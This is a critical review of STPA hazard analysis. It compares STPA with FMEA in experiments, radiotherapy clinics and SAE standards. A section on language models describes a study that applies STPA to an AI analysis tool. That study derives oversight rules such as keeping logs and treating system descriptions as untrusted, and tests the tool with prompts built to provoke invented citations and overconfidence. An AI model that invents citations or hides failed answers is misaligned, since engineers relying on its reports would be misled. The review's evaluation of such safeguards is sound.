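The closest thing to a proper experiment is Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), conducted at the University of Stuttgart. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Over three sessions, each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA, each on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance device). Between them, the groups used every method on every system. The students had two hours of training in each method and up to two hours for each task, and didn't know the hypotheses. At the end of each session, each group agreed on one list of software safety requirements.

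| Method | Average share of requirements | Average share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The differences in the first column and the extra time STPA took were both statistically significant. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner called STPA less efficient because they defined efficiency as time alone. But the STPA groups listed about a third more requirements than the FMEA groups in about a quarter more time, so they listed slightly more requirements per minute.

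Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which normally means the share of all correct answers that someone finds. Here the total includes only the requirements that the three methods produced. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the researchers had combined the lists without removing duplicates. In effect, the column compares raw counts, which depend on how finely each group divided its requirements. There were only nine lists, three for each method. The researchers counted the requirements themselves, and their group at Stuttgart develops software for STPA.

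Other researchers have tried to get beyond raw counts by checking each analyst's results against a benchmark that experts prepared. They borrow four terms from signal detection theory. A risk on both lists is a hit, one that the analyst missed is a miss, one that only the analyst listed is a false alarm, and one that both left out is a correct rejection. The Matthews correlation coefficient combines all four:

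MCC = (hits × correct rejections − false alarms × misses) / √[(hits + false alarms) × (hits + misses) × (correct rejections + false alarms) × (correct rejections + misses)]

A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the benchmark, and 0 means no better than chance. An analyst can't raise this score just by listing more items, because the extra items also produce false alarms.

McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023), in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, used this approach on an invented workplace where people do heavy manual work. Of the four methods tested, including FRAM, STPA had the highest coefficient, the highest hit rate and the second-lowest rate of false alarms. However, only one analyst used each method, so STPA may have done well because its analyst was the best of the four.

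*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) compared STPA with two other systems methods, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. Analysts using STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate agreement with the benchmark, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Because the study compared only systems methods, its result is not evidence about whether STPA is better than FMEA.

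No independent list of a system's true hazards exists, so a benchmark is only another analysis by experts. If someone using STPA finds a real hazard that the experts missed, the scoring counts it as a false alarm. This penalises the kind of discovery that STPA's supporters say it makes possible.

An accident can partly test an earlier STPA analysis. *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, a 2019 article by Leveson, describes a new naval vessel whose positioning system her group had analysed. The vessel went into service based on the official risk assessment, without regard to the STPA results. Within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine in a way that Leveson writes "sounds like" one of the STPA scenarios. However, an analysis with hundreds of scenarios has a good chance of including one that resembles any given accident. To judge the match, an outsider would need to see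 the scenario as written before the collision and know how many others were on the list.

### Ranking, agreement and knowing when to stop

Critics have long complained that STPA gives no probabilities and therefore no ranking. Car makers work around this by using ratings from ISO 26262. Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues suggest a similar hybrid for new mining systems in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*. In their approach, a team takes control actions from an STPA diagram and rates the effects of each failure on an ordinary risk matrix.

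Leveson's 2019 article recommends changing the risk matrix to rate whole hazards instead of single failures, and to replace likelihood with the strength of the controls that designers could put in place. A hazard that a hardware interlock can block would then rank below one that only training can address. This gives a team an order to work in even when every scenario ends in a death. The ratings still depend on judgement, and they measure how hard a hazard is to control, not how often it will arise.

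Leveson's case against conventional likelihood estimates is stronger. The official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable. The assessors based the low likelihood on backup hardware and careful software development. Backup hardware protects against wear, but two copies of a flawed design share the same flaw, and careful programming does not fix a missing requirement. She reports that the STPA team found realistic ways that every failure dismissed as improbable could happen.

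A related problem is that FMEA's risk priority number, the product of the severity, probability and detectability scores, can be low even when the severity is high. On Beer's worksheet, an attack that impersonates one of the car's measuring devices has the maximum severity of 5, but a probability of 1 and a detectability of 3, so its risk priority number is only 15 out of a possible 125. Sulaman and colleagues acknowledge that the number can mislead in a case like this.

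Another objection is that different analysts get different results. Hulme and colleagues tested whether even the same analyst gets the same results on a second attempt, and found only weak to moderate consistency for STPA. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, a study of 30 expert analysts, also reports weak to moderate correlations for CAST (STPA's counterpart for investigating accidents) and two rival methods.

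Rival systems methods did no better, but this is a weak defence of STPA. It would be more useful to have several people analyse the system separately and then combine their lists. In *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, a study of Net-HARMS, individual participants performed poorly against an expert analysis, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled their results. If the same holds for STPA, a company could reduce the problem of variation by paying for several analyses instead of one.

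STPA also lacks a formal rule for when to stop looking for causes. Sulaman and colleagues report that Fleming and colleagues offer a practical one, which is to stop once you can design an effective safeguard. The turntable interlock that the Therac-25 lacked fits this rule, since it would have worked whatever the programming error was. The rule is less helpful when the safeguard depends on the cause. For instance, an engineer can't tell how much training is "sufficient" for BYD's driving model without knowing what the model gets wrong. The rule also doesn't help an analyst who has missed an unsafe control action, since it only limits how far to look for the causes of those already listed.

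### How much work it takes

There is little evidence that STPA takes less work than FMEA, although its stopping rule is supposed to save effort because the analyst does not have to begin by listing every possible failure. In Stuttgart, beginners analysing small systems took 22 minutes longer on average with STPA than with FMEA. Sulaman and colleagues estimated that their two analyses took about the same time, but they made the estimate afterwards and did not keep precise records. *Hazard Analysis Using STPA* (Sulaman, 2014), the original study of the braking system, described the effort as "moderate".

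STPA also takes effort to learn. Hassall and colleagues held three one-day workshops in 2021, each with eight or nine people from the mining industry. Participants applied four methods to automated trucks, underground coal cutting or a remotely operated coal plant. The methods were STPA, a version of FMEA, HAZID (a guided discussion of what could go wrong) and SAfER (which examines how people make decisions). Participants rated STPA lowest for ease of learning, at 3.25 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for HAZID. They rated it second for effectiveness, at 3.83, just behind SAfER at 3.96.

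These gaps are small, and one group's feedback after the workshop was never collected. STPA also came last each day, when people were presumably tired. Some participants particularly liked drawing the control structure, which one described as a good way to get the team to agree on how the system worked. Hassall and colleagues concluded that no single method was enough.

The workload grows quickly on larger systems. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, work through a system with only 20 control actions. If every action can be unsafe in all four ways, and each unsafe control action has four kinds of loss scenario, the totals are:

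20 × 4 = 80 unsafe control actions, and 80 × 4 = 320 loss scenarios

On these assumptions, the number of scenarios grows in proportion to the number of control actions, at 16 for each, rather than exponentially as they warn. The workload is still heavy, because somebody has to write, check and file each scenario, and work out which ones are out of date when the design changes.

### Language models as analysts

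Much of this work involves asking the same few questions throughout a diagram, so researchers have tried giving it to large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Qi, Zhao and colleagues began with a case study of ChatGPT in 2023 and, according to Raeisdanaei and colleagues, found the results unreliable without human intervention. ChatGPT could not yet accept images, so it worked without the control structure diagram. Of two other early studies, one judged fewer than half of the outputs correct and the other about half.

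Raeisdanaei and colleagues used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that can read diagrams. People still did the first two steps of STPA, defining the losses and hazards and drawing the control structure. The model then received all of this, along with some examples, and wrote 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios for the airliner brake controller in the STPA handbook. Annotators who knew STPA sorted the results:

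| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The score for loss scenarios overstates how many were useful. The list of hazards included some from unrelated examples in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios led to these hazards. One scenario reads, in full, "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection." The annotators marked all 22 as correct and useful, although they contribute nothing to an analysis of an airliner's brakes. Without them, the number of useful scenarios falls from 49 to 27. Several of the published scenarios also give only a broken part as the cause, which an FMEA would already list.

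The unsafe control actions were limited to the brake system, but they also contained mistakes. One of the first five links the controller's failure to engage automatic braking to aircraft flying too close together, even though wheel brakes have no effect in the air.

In a second test, the model was tested on which losses each hazard could lead to, across 75 possible pairs. Its answers matched the handbook's on 66. In the other nine, the model added a link that the handbook lacks, and some of these links may be right. For instance, the handbook does not connect "a nonpatient is unnecessarily exposed to radiation" with injury to a patient or nonpatient, and it clearly should. A model that suggests links for an engineer to accept or reject could therefore help catch oversights. However, the handbook was probably in GPT-4o's training data, so the model might do worse on a company's unpublished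 design.

In the team's proposed workflow, an engineer reviews everything the model writes and adds whatever is missing. The experiment measured how many of the model's entries were good, but not how many dangers the model missed or how much time the engineer saved.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) applies STPA to the AI assistant itself and describes a tool that does not rely on the model to be thorough. After the model proposes a control structure, ordinary software creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill in each entry or explain why the combination does not apply. Other checks flag vague wording, overconfidence and citations of standards that are not on a reference list.

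The team then treated this kind of tool as the system under analysis. Its controllers include the language model, the software checks and the engineer. Unsafe control actions include sending out a report while the checks still show errors and changing the model's instructions between runs without recording it. The team used such cases to derive eight rules for running the tool, such as keeping logs and treating system descriptions as untrusted. It also wrote 21 rules for the analysis itself and placed the rules in the model's instructions.

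To test the rules, the team wrote 20 requests designed to provoke errors such as invented citations, skipped categories and unjustified certainty. Adding the 21 rules for the analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, and the share of fully safe responses from 10% to 80%. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. Specific rules evidently help, at least against the errors they were written to prevent.

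The paper's other main result is harder to interpret. When two strong Claude models analysed the tool, their output covered all eight of the rules for running it, while a weaker pair of OpenAI models covered three. Tetteh and colleagues take this as evidence that a capable model can derive the rules from the tool's design. But both pairs had received the eight rules in their instructions, and the scoring was based on matching keywords. In a better test, which left the rules out, the weaker pair covered six of the eight in one run and an average of 4.7 over three runs. This suggests that a model can identify many of these dangers unaided. In an earlier run, coverage had seemed to jump to eight only with the fullest instructions, but the team openly reported that the jump disappeared when they repeated the test with fixed settings.

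Changing the model can affect the results as much as changing the human analyst. Tetteh and colleagues gave models from five companies the same instructions for analysing an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced an average of 183. The blanks ensure that a model considers all four types of unsafe control action for each command it lists, but the model also decides which controllers and commands to list. One model returned eight incomplete answers, which the tool marked as "not applicable". The log records these failures, but a reader who doesn't check it could mistake a failed answer for a judgement that no danger exists.

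Comparing the models' lists raised the same matching problem that Sulaman and Beer had solved by hand. The tool's first method matched items by their labels, so it reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. Its replacement looks for shared words but still finds far fewer matches than a method that compares meanings.

An engineer therefore still has to decide which entries are real, which are duplicates and which are missing. At five minutes each, checking 183 unsafe control actions would take about 15 hours, not including any work on loss scenarios. Checking 45 would take less than four hours. But the comparison between models measured the number of entries and the themes they covered, so it doesn't show how many real dangers the shorter list leaves out.

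## STPA in radiotherapy clinics, 2019 to 2026

In radiotherapy, a minority of hospital staff have begun to use STPA on their own treatments as part of ordinary preparation for a new machine. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 hazard analyses of X-ray treatment, found in searches that ended in July 2024. About 75% used FMEA, 10% used variants of it, 10% used STPA and the rest used other methods.

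That 10% amounts to six studies, most of them by a small group of researchers. Todd Pawlicki, a medical physicist at the University of California San Diego who led the 2016 radiosurgery study, co-wrote four of them. A co-author of the STPA handbook worked on the fifth, Yamaguchi and Thomas's *A system safety approach* (2019), which concentrated on how a clinic might treat the wrong patient. The sixth, from the Netherlands, was Silvis-Cividjian, Verbakel and Admiraal's *Using a systems-theoretic approach to analyze safety* (2020). It identified 142 unsafe control actions and compared them with an earlier FMEA. It reported the same hazards and some new ones, though a second analysis usually finds some that the first missed.

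### Why most clinics use FMEA

Much of FMEA's lead comes from one report. In 2003 the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) set up Task Group 100 (TG-100) to rethink how clinics manage treatment quality. Huq, Fraass and colleagues (2016) wrote in *The report of Task Group 100 of the AAPM* that physicists' checks concentrated on whether each device met its specifications. Analyses of incidents had traced far more of them to flaws in the process that takes a patient from first consultation to last treatment than to device failures.

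That diagnosis could have led to STPA as easily as to FMEA, but Leveson did not publish STAMP until 2004, and the task group wanted tools that other high-risk industries already accepted. It chose process maps, FMEA and fault trees. Its worked example, on a common form of radiotherapy, listed 216 failure modes.

American hospitals also had an administrative reason to choose FMEA. Since 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits them, had required each one to assess the risks of a high-risk procedure every year. It did not prescribe a method, but it published a manual on FMEA, and Huq and colleagues thought it clearly expected hospitals to use FMEA. A clinic that chose FMEA therefore had instructions, an example from its own profession and an accreditor who knew the format, while one that chose STPA had to work from a general handbook.

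Recent radiotherapy guidance and teaching still rely on FMEA rather than STPA. *Systematizing the risk management process in clinical radiotherapy practice* explains that the German Society of Medical Physics based its recent guidance on a method derived from FMEA, and *A group-based hands-on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* (2026) is still based on TG-100.

STPA is also harder to start. Silvis-Cividjian and colleagues found the modelling challenging for beginners. *Applying a System-Theoretic Accident Modeling Process (STAMP) to an Incident* (Eijssen, Schouenberg and Silvis, 2023) describes how a team used CAST to reinvestigate a proton therapy incident at the Maastro clinic in the Netherlands. They found much the same causes as an earlier investigation using another method, PRISMA. CAST added recommendations for organisations outside the clinic, while some of the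 PRISMA recommendations were more specific. Staff found the control diagrams cumbersome, and the team thought this made the method less likely to be adopted.

### Replanning with the patient on the table

Most of the recent STPA work concerns *online adaptive radiotherapy*. A course of radiotherapy usually consists of many sessions, called fractions, which all follow one plan based on a scan taken beforehand. But the tumour may shift slightly after the scan as the bladder fills and empties and gas moves through the bowel, so clinics also irradiate a margin of tissue around it. In online adaptive treatment, staff make a new plan at each session, which may let them use a smaller margin.

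The best-known system for doing this with CT images is Ethos, made by Varian. Wegener, Käthner and colleagues (2024), in *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis*, describe a typical session at the University Hospital in Würzburg, and *CBCT-Based Online Adaptive, Ultra-Hypofractionated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* adds details of the planning:

1. Radiation therapists position the patient and take a cone-beam CT scan on the treatment machine.
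2. AI software outlines the organs near the tumour. Staff correct the outlines.
3. The software calculates two plans. One applies the original plan to the day's anatomy and the other is new.
4. A radiation oncologist chooses between them, and a physicist checks the dose with separate software.
5. The therapists take a second scan, because the patient may have moved in the meantime. They correct the position and start the beam.

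The timing of each command matters more here than in conventional treatment because a correct plan goes out of date while the patient waits. One patient at Würzburg waited so long that they emptied their bladder against instructions, which changed the anatomy the plan was based on.

The patient's data also has to pass between programs and people. At Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, staff order the first scan in the hospital's own software and outline the tumour in a program from MIM Software. They enter the prescription in MOSAIQ, a records system made by Elekta, and transfer the scan through one Varian program into another to make the plan. During treatment, two therapists, a physicist, a dosimetrist (who prepares treatment plans) and a radiation oncologist work together at the console. Any of these people can act on out-of-date information if a colleague has changed it in another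 program, even if all the programs work.

### Halcyon and Ethos

Pawlicki's group began with the Halcyon, the Varian machine on which Ethos is built. Its 2019 analysis identified 144 unsafe control actions and 385 causal scenarios, according to the review by Hindmarsh and colleagues. *Risk Assessment as a tool in radiation therapy quality assurance*, a summary from IOMP, the international body for medical physics, reports that the analysis pointed to ways to reduce some of the traditional tests done before a machine enters service. This is unusual, because hazard analyses tend to add tests.

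*A system-based operational assessment of external beam radiotherapy* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2022) then compared the Halcyon, the Ethos and a conventional machine, the TrueBeam. It counted injury, lost treatment capacity and overspending as losses. Each machine needed 18 to 20 control actions, which led to between 254 and 267 scenarios. About three-quarters of the scenarios concerned safety, and 48% involved human decisions. Because 29% affected more than one of the three objectives, a clinic could sometimes justify a safety measure by the time or money it would save.

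In a third study, Wong and Pawlicki worked with colleagues from four treatment centres to examine decisions at the Ethos console. *Safety and Efficiency Analysis of Operational Decision-Making* (Wong, Byrne and colleagues, 2024) identified 6 control actions, 18 ways in which they could be unsafe or inefficient, and 97 scenarios. Correcting the outlines produced the most scenarios and positioning the patient the fewest. Seventeen scenarios came from having specialists support the treatment staff, in the room or remotely. The team concluded that clinics should train the treatment staff to make these decisions with little or no support at the console.

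The 17 scenarios show that coordination can go wrong, but not that smaller teams are safer, because a visiting specialist also catches mistakes and a list of hazards does not record how often.

### A year of monthly meetings in Boston

*Systems-theoretic process analysis of a CT-guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (Foote, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) reports how Massachusetts General analysed its own Ethos programme. The team consisted of four physicists, a physics resident and two dosimetrists. None had used Ethos on patients before. They met for an hour a month for a year, and each worked several hours between meetings. Treatments began during the study, so the team could draw on its early experience.

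The team took their losses and hazards from the 2019 Halcyon study and drew a control structure with 119 control actions. The physicists then checked each action against the four categories of unsafe control action. They worked through several together and divided up the rest, and a second physicist and the resident reviewed each one.

One of their cases concerns setup information, which tells therapists how to position the patient. The paper supplies the omission, its causes and its rating for detectability, and the other entries are illustrative:

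1. **Control action:** the therapist copies the setup information from MOSAIQ into Ethos.
2. **Unsafe control action:** the therapist does not copy it before the patient's treatment.
3. **Causes:** the therapist forgets, or doesn't know where in Ethos to enter it.
4. **Hazards:** staff position the patient wrongly and deliver the radiation incorrectly, or they lose time finding the information.
5. **Detectability:** low, because the clinic's existing checks are unlikely to reveal the omission.
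6. **Remedy:** therapists receive training on Ethos, and the team confirms the setup before each treatment.

The team found 496 unsafe control actions, an average of about four for each control action. Of these, 262 could lead to incorrect radiation and 448 to delays or strain on the workflow. The most frequent causes were distraction or accidental omission (20.1%), rushing (17.2%) and poor or missing training (15.9%). Managers can't use a label as broad as "rushing" to work out why people hurried.

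Foote and colleagues stress that most unsafe control actions came from people's interactions with the system and few from failures of the system itself. That result is partly due to their control structure, in which only staff are controllers and every command goes from a person to a program. The Ethos software determines organ outlines and the shape of a plan, but the diagram shows its output as feedback to the staff. An analyst who made the software a controller would also have asked when it might propose a dangerous outline and what information it lacked.

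The clinic made several changes as a result. All staff who work on adaptive treatments must now qualify through a credentialing programme. A trained physicist reviews each adapted plan before the doctor does, and leads a short team meeting before each treatment. Afterwards the physicist writes a note for the next team, and a second physicist reviews the session.

These measures all take staff time, and the 2025 review found a similar pattern. Of its studies, 62% recommended new or revised procedures and 54% recommended extra checks. Hindmarsh and colleagues found no study that recommended dropping a safeguard against a low-ranked danger, although TG-100 had hoped that risk analysis would free staff from ineffective checks. Clinics add checks, they suggest, because redesigning a process is harder and only the vendor can change the software. In the Boston example, an automatic transfer from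 MOSAIQ to Ethos would mean the therapist could not forget this step, but the hospital controls neither program.

The Boston measures also conflict with the advice to keep specialists away from the console. Foote and colleagues accept that some of the measures may become unnecessary once adaptive treatment is routine. Würzburg's FMEA team compared its usual staffing with a hypothetical arrangement in which two therapists treat alone after the first session. The average risk scores hardly differed. Neither hospital tried both arrangements on patients, so it is still unclear who should be in the room.

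### Following a tumour as it moves

*A prospective hazard analysis of real-time adaptive helical tomotherapy* (Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) examines Accuray's Radixact, a machine that adapts while the beam is on. In helical tomotherapy, a narrow beam circles the patient as the couch moves through the machine. The Radixact's tracking system, Synchrony, takes an X-ray image every few seconds and shifts the beam to follow the tumour. For tumours that move with breathing, a camera also tracks the surface of the body.

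Four outside physicists led the analysis for a large public hospital. Two physicists and two therapists from the hospital reviewed most of it. The model covered the path from the doctor's first decisions to treatment. It contained 21 control actions, from which the teams derived 108 unsafe control actions and 595 causal scenarios. They treated the vendor's tracking software as a black box because the hospital could change only the software's settings.

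Those settings supplied one of the most useful results. They determine, for example, how far the tumour can stray before the machine pauses the beam. One unsafe control action is that the therapist does not provide the patient's settings when loading the plan. The analysts found nine scenarios for it, including these:

- The therapist believes that the default settings are suitable.
- A colleague worked out personal settings but recorded them in the wrong place.
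- The therapist entered the right settings, but the system went back to the defaults before treatment.

With the wrong settings, the machine may pause too often and prolong the session, or allow too much movement and aim poorly. The team proposed testing how sensitive the tracking is to each setting, writing a quick reference guide for therapists and agreeing on one place to record each patient's values. The first proposal is particularly valuable because it shows that nobody at the hospital yet knew which settings mattered most.

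The scenario count includes some repetition, since two of the nine entries describe, in slightly different words, a therapist who doesn't know why personal settings matter. Hindmarsh and colleagues estimate that an experienced team would need 200 to 250 hours for a similar analysis and would spend most of that time on the model and the causal scenarios. They also describe a steep learning curve, even though this was the outside team's second STPA.

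### Deciding what to leave alone

STPA does not rank its results, which critics in other fields had long complained about, so both clinics added a filter of their own:

| | Foote and colleagues | Hindmarsh and colleagues (tomotherapy) |
|---|---|---|
| Control actions | 119 | 21 |
| Unsafe control actions | 496 | 108 |
| Filter | Would existing checks detect it? | Does it interest the clinical team? |
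| Kept for further work | 239 unsafe control actions (48%) | 61 scenarios (10%) |

The Boston filter resembles the detectability score in FMEA with the scale reversed, so a high rating means existing checks would catch the problem. The team rated 257 unsafe control actions high and set them aside, then rated 144 medium and 95 low. According to the paper's description of its method, the team would discuss only unsafe control actions that could cause incorrect radiation, but the total of 239 includes all those rated medium or low.

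At the tomotherapy clinic, a scenario counted as "interesting" if existing procedures did not cover it, if it was new or specific to Synchrony, or if it was hard to prevent. Staff scored each scenario from 1 to 10, and the analysts sorted them into five groups. They put 440 of the 595 scenarios in the lowest group, often because current practice already dealt with them. Hindmarsh and colleagues acknowledge that the scores reflect one department's recent experience and would not transfer to another.

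Both filters save work by relying on the clinic's existing checks, which is reasonable as long as the checks are independent of the errors they should catch. Many of Boston's outlining errors received a medium rating because a radiation oncologist reviews the outlines before the software makes a plan. But the oncologist reviews them in the same session, while the patient waits, so the pressure that makes one person rush can affect the reviewer too. A clinic also needs to keep the entries it has filtered out, in case it later drops a check, as AECL did with the Therac-20's protective circuits.

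### Comparing predictions with events

Foote and colleagues could not measure whether their changes reduced errors, because they revised the workflow and the analysis at the same time. They report that in more than 600 fractions, nobody observed an unsafe control action missing from their list. That is encouraging, but during the first year of treatment the team could still add what it learned from patients to the list. The list is also so long that any given mistake would probably match something on it.

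Würzburg's FMEA was tested more strictly. Before treating its first patients with Ethos in 2022, the hospital had listed 122 failure modes from training sessions and trial runs. For the next year, staff recorded every irregularity, including errors they caught in time. Across 400 adaptive fractions, they logged 126 irregularities, 66 of which concerned adaptive treatment.

Wegener and colleagues found that many of the predicted failures had happened or nearly happened. The most common irregularity in adaptive treatments, with 24 reports, was an inadequate target outline suggested by the software. The team had not foreseen some problems. In one case, the target was longer than on the planning scan and no longer fitted in the treatment field, and the machine could not add a second field during the session. In another, a few stray clicks could stop the software from updating certain outlines,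 so they kept their shape from the original plan.

The predicted order of the risks was less accurate. Of the 20 failure modes that ranked highest after a year, only 7 had been in the original top 20. Eleven had ranked lower, and two were new. Some of the change came from the clinic dealing with several of its early worries. The team had also merged some entries and changed its scoring scale, so the two rankings are not strictly comparable. But some problems, such as those with planning templates, rose because they occurred more often than the team had expected. A ranking made before anyone has used a machine is partly a guess, so a new programme loses less than it might seem by using STPA, which does not rank risks.

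The two new entries in the top 20 came from steps the clinic had added itself. Ethos did not send the delivered dose to the clinic's records system, so staff had to enter each session by hand. In non-adaptive treatments on the same machine, they missed at least 27 entries in the year. Sometimes a colleague noticed and entered the missing session on the next treatment day, which created a second error that was especially hard to detect. A control structure should help with this kind of problem, because the analyst has to ask how the records system receives data about what the treatment machine has done, but no clinic has yet shown that an STPA team would have predicted this one.

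The Würzburg review took about 100 hours of staff time for meetings and scoring and a similar amount for preparation, which is close to the estimate for the tomotherapy STPA. It relied on voluntary reports, most of them about errors that routine checks had caught, so it is better evidence of how well the team anticipated problems than of harm to patients. A clinic could test an STPA the same way if it stopped adding scenarios before the first treatment and then counted the reported events that none of them covered.

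## How STPA entered published standards

FMEA became the usual method in hospitals partly because accreditors already knew its format. An engineer who used STPA could cite Leveson's textbook and, from 2018, the handbook. But auditors normally check a company's work against a published standard, and no standards body published a document devoted to STPA for cars or hospitals until 2022.

A standard can permit, recommend or require a method. Engineers can use a permitted method without having to defend the choice, but they can also ignore it. A standard can also set rules for doing STPA properly without requiring anyone to use it, and the most important STPA standard does this.

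### The SAE task force

SAE International, an engineering society that publishes standards for cars and aircraft, began work on an STPA document in 2018. Mark Vernacchia, a former technical fellow at General Motors, chairs the task force. Vernacchia (2025) recounts in *Learnings from Creation of SAE J3307* that the members set out to write a standard but were not familiar with the difference between an SAE standard and an SAE recommended practice. Their draft became a recommended practice, J3187.

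SAE International published *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices* in February 2022. It offers car engineers teaching material and advice on using STPA within a safety assessment. A 2023 revision under the same title widened the advice from cars to any industry.

The task force found some of its members at informal sessions of MIT's STAMP workshop, where PSI's engineers had presented their proton therapy trial in 2012. They came from car makers such as General Motors, Ford and Volkswagen, from Boeing, Google and Waymo, and from MIT itself. Several organisations, including Continental and the Volpe center, had already used STPA in published studies. The European STAMP Workshop and Conference was in its eleventh year by 2024. Its *Book of abstracts and presentations* (2024) covers topics from AI in airport security to fire protection rules for Greek forests.

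Lawrence Wong of UC San Diego Health, who had worked with Pawlicki on the Ethos studies, linked hospitals to the task force. In *Innovation and Lessons Learned from Applying STPA for Medical Device*, presented at MIT's 2024 workshop, Vernacchia and Wong (2024) analysed an automated external defibrillator, the device that bystanders use to restart a heart. Their first control structure followed the instructions in the manual. After asking whether rescuers really work that way, they corrected the command for placing the pads and added one for moving the patient. They also warned against dropping a command from the analysis too early because it seems harmless.

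Vernacchia and Wong announced two further documents at the workshop. J3307, a standard for all industries, was due that autumn and came out about half a year late. J3187-5 would collect techniques that had worked on healthcare systems. The task force was still developing it in September 2025, and there is no sign that SAE has published it since.

### What J3307 requires

SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), or J3307, is dated 25 March and runs to 42 pages. The next day, Vernacchia (2025) told the MIT workshop in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* that J3307 covers what an analysis must contain, while J3187 covers how to do one. J3307 divides each of STPA's four steps into smaller ones and gives the objectives and activities for each, along with the results that the team must document.

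J3307 also covers who takes part in the work, what managers have to support, and what a facilitator does. One appendix contains an example STPA implementation plan, and another deals with estimating risk, which STPA itself leaves out. Practitioners should also keep up with improvements to STPA, which is sensible advice for an analyst but which an auditor will find hard to check. Vernacchia's example of an improvement was a new way of writing loss scenarios that John Thomas, co-author of the handbook, introduced in 2024.

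These requirements apply only to a team that claims to have followed J3307. SAE International says companies "may" use the standard to meet contractual or regulatory requirements. The standard becomes binding when a customer writes it into a contract, and SAE's examples include a defence contract that mandates STPA.

Thomas and William Young, a former US Air Force commander who created a version of STPA for security, have used J3307 to audit a real project. A government had paid for several years of STPA on an important information system and was disappointed with the results. Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, scored the project on 70 items:

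| Score | Meaning | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not addressed | 57 |
| 1 | Partially addressed | 10 |
| 2 | Mostly addressed | 1 |
| 3 | Fully addressed | 0 |
| None | Not applicable | 2 |

The engineers were talented and used STPA's vocabulary, but they skipped most of the work the standard requires. Thomas and Young attributed this to the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training and an implementation plan. They acknowledged that J3307 didn't exist until March 2025, which partly explains the low scores.

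The audit gave the sponsor evidence for deciding whether to continue, change course or pause. Thomas and Young add that without a standard, people might have concluded that "STPA doesn't work". That would have been unfair, because the team had barely applied the method. But if people blame every disappointing project on poor execution, no result can count against STPA. A project that scored well on J3307 and still missed serious hazards would be much more informative. The audit measured whether the team had followed the procedure, so a high score would not have shown that the team's list of hazards was good.

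J3307 could still improve comparisons between methods. After Sulaman's braking study, for instance, a defender of STPA could blame the analyst for the result. Researchers can now have an outsider grade an STPA analysis against J3307 before anyone knows how its results compare with the other method's.

### Written by its users

According to Vernacchia, 95% of the task force's members practise STPA, and the other 5% are familiar with it. The group is well qualified to decide how to do an STPA, but people who had looked at STPA and preferred another method were unlikely to join, so it is poorly placed to judge whether a company should choose STPA over FMEA.

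SAE's procedure provides some outside scrutiny. The sponsoring committee reviews a document for 28 days and then votes in a 14-day ballot, and the task force has to respond to every comment. Vernacchia mentions one objection, from a member of SAE's Motor Vehicle Council who thought J3307 should be a recommended practice rather than a standard. Vernacchia dismisses this as "pure opinion" and says the task force answered it by pointing to J1739, SAE's existing standard for FMEA, which had served as the template. That precedent shows that SAE can issue a standard for an analysis method, but it isn't evidence of how well STPA works.

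Some of the method's advocates also have a commercial interest in its rules. Thomas advises companies on STPA and Young works as a consultant. For important projects, they recommend certified practitioners, a formal plan and a lead STPA engineer who signs off the work. The failed project suggests that training and guidance matter, so the advice may well be right, but it comes from people who sell such help. Such interests are not unusual, since few people would spend years drafting a standard for a method they didn't use.

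### Connected medical devices

STPA entered a medical standard through a committee that had a different purpose. Suppose one company's monitor measures a patient's breathing and, when the breathing slows, sends a command to another company's pump to stop giving a painkiller. Each company can manage the risks of its own device under ISO 14971 and still overlook what happens if the command arrives late. Hatcliff, Vasserman and colleagues (2018) argued in *Challenges of Distributed Risk Management for Medical Application Platforms* that ISO 14971 concentrates on self-contained devices from a single manufacturer and does not deal adequately with systems like this one. In STPA, the monitor is a controller, the stop command is its control action and the command's late arrival is an ordinary loss scenario.

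UL 2800-1, *Standard for Safety for Medical Device Interoperability* (2019), addresses these connected systems. AAMI, a US association for medical technology, and the safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL) produced the first edition. The standard sets requirements for the whole life of a connected system. Each company has to manage the weaknesses of its own product and tell the others what they need to know to connect to it safely.

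The 2022 edition of UL's medical device interoperability standard names STPA as a way to analyse hazards across the system and examine its control loops, according to MIT's *STPA in Industry Standards and Processes*, a list of documents that refer to the method. This encourages the use of STPA but does not require it. The reference probably goes back to 2019, because UL Standards & Engagement (2022) explained that the new edition split the 2019 edition into four standards without changing the technical content. A third edition, UL's *Medical Device Interoperability* (2026), replaced the 2022 edition in January, so a manufacturer that wants to cite the reference should check the current text.

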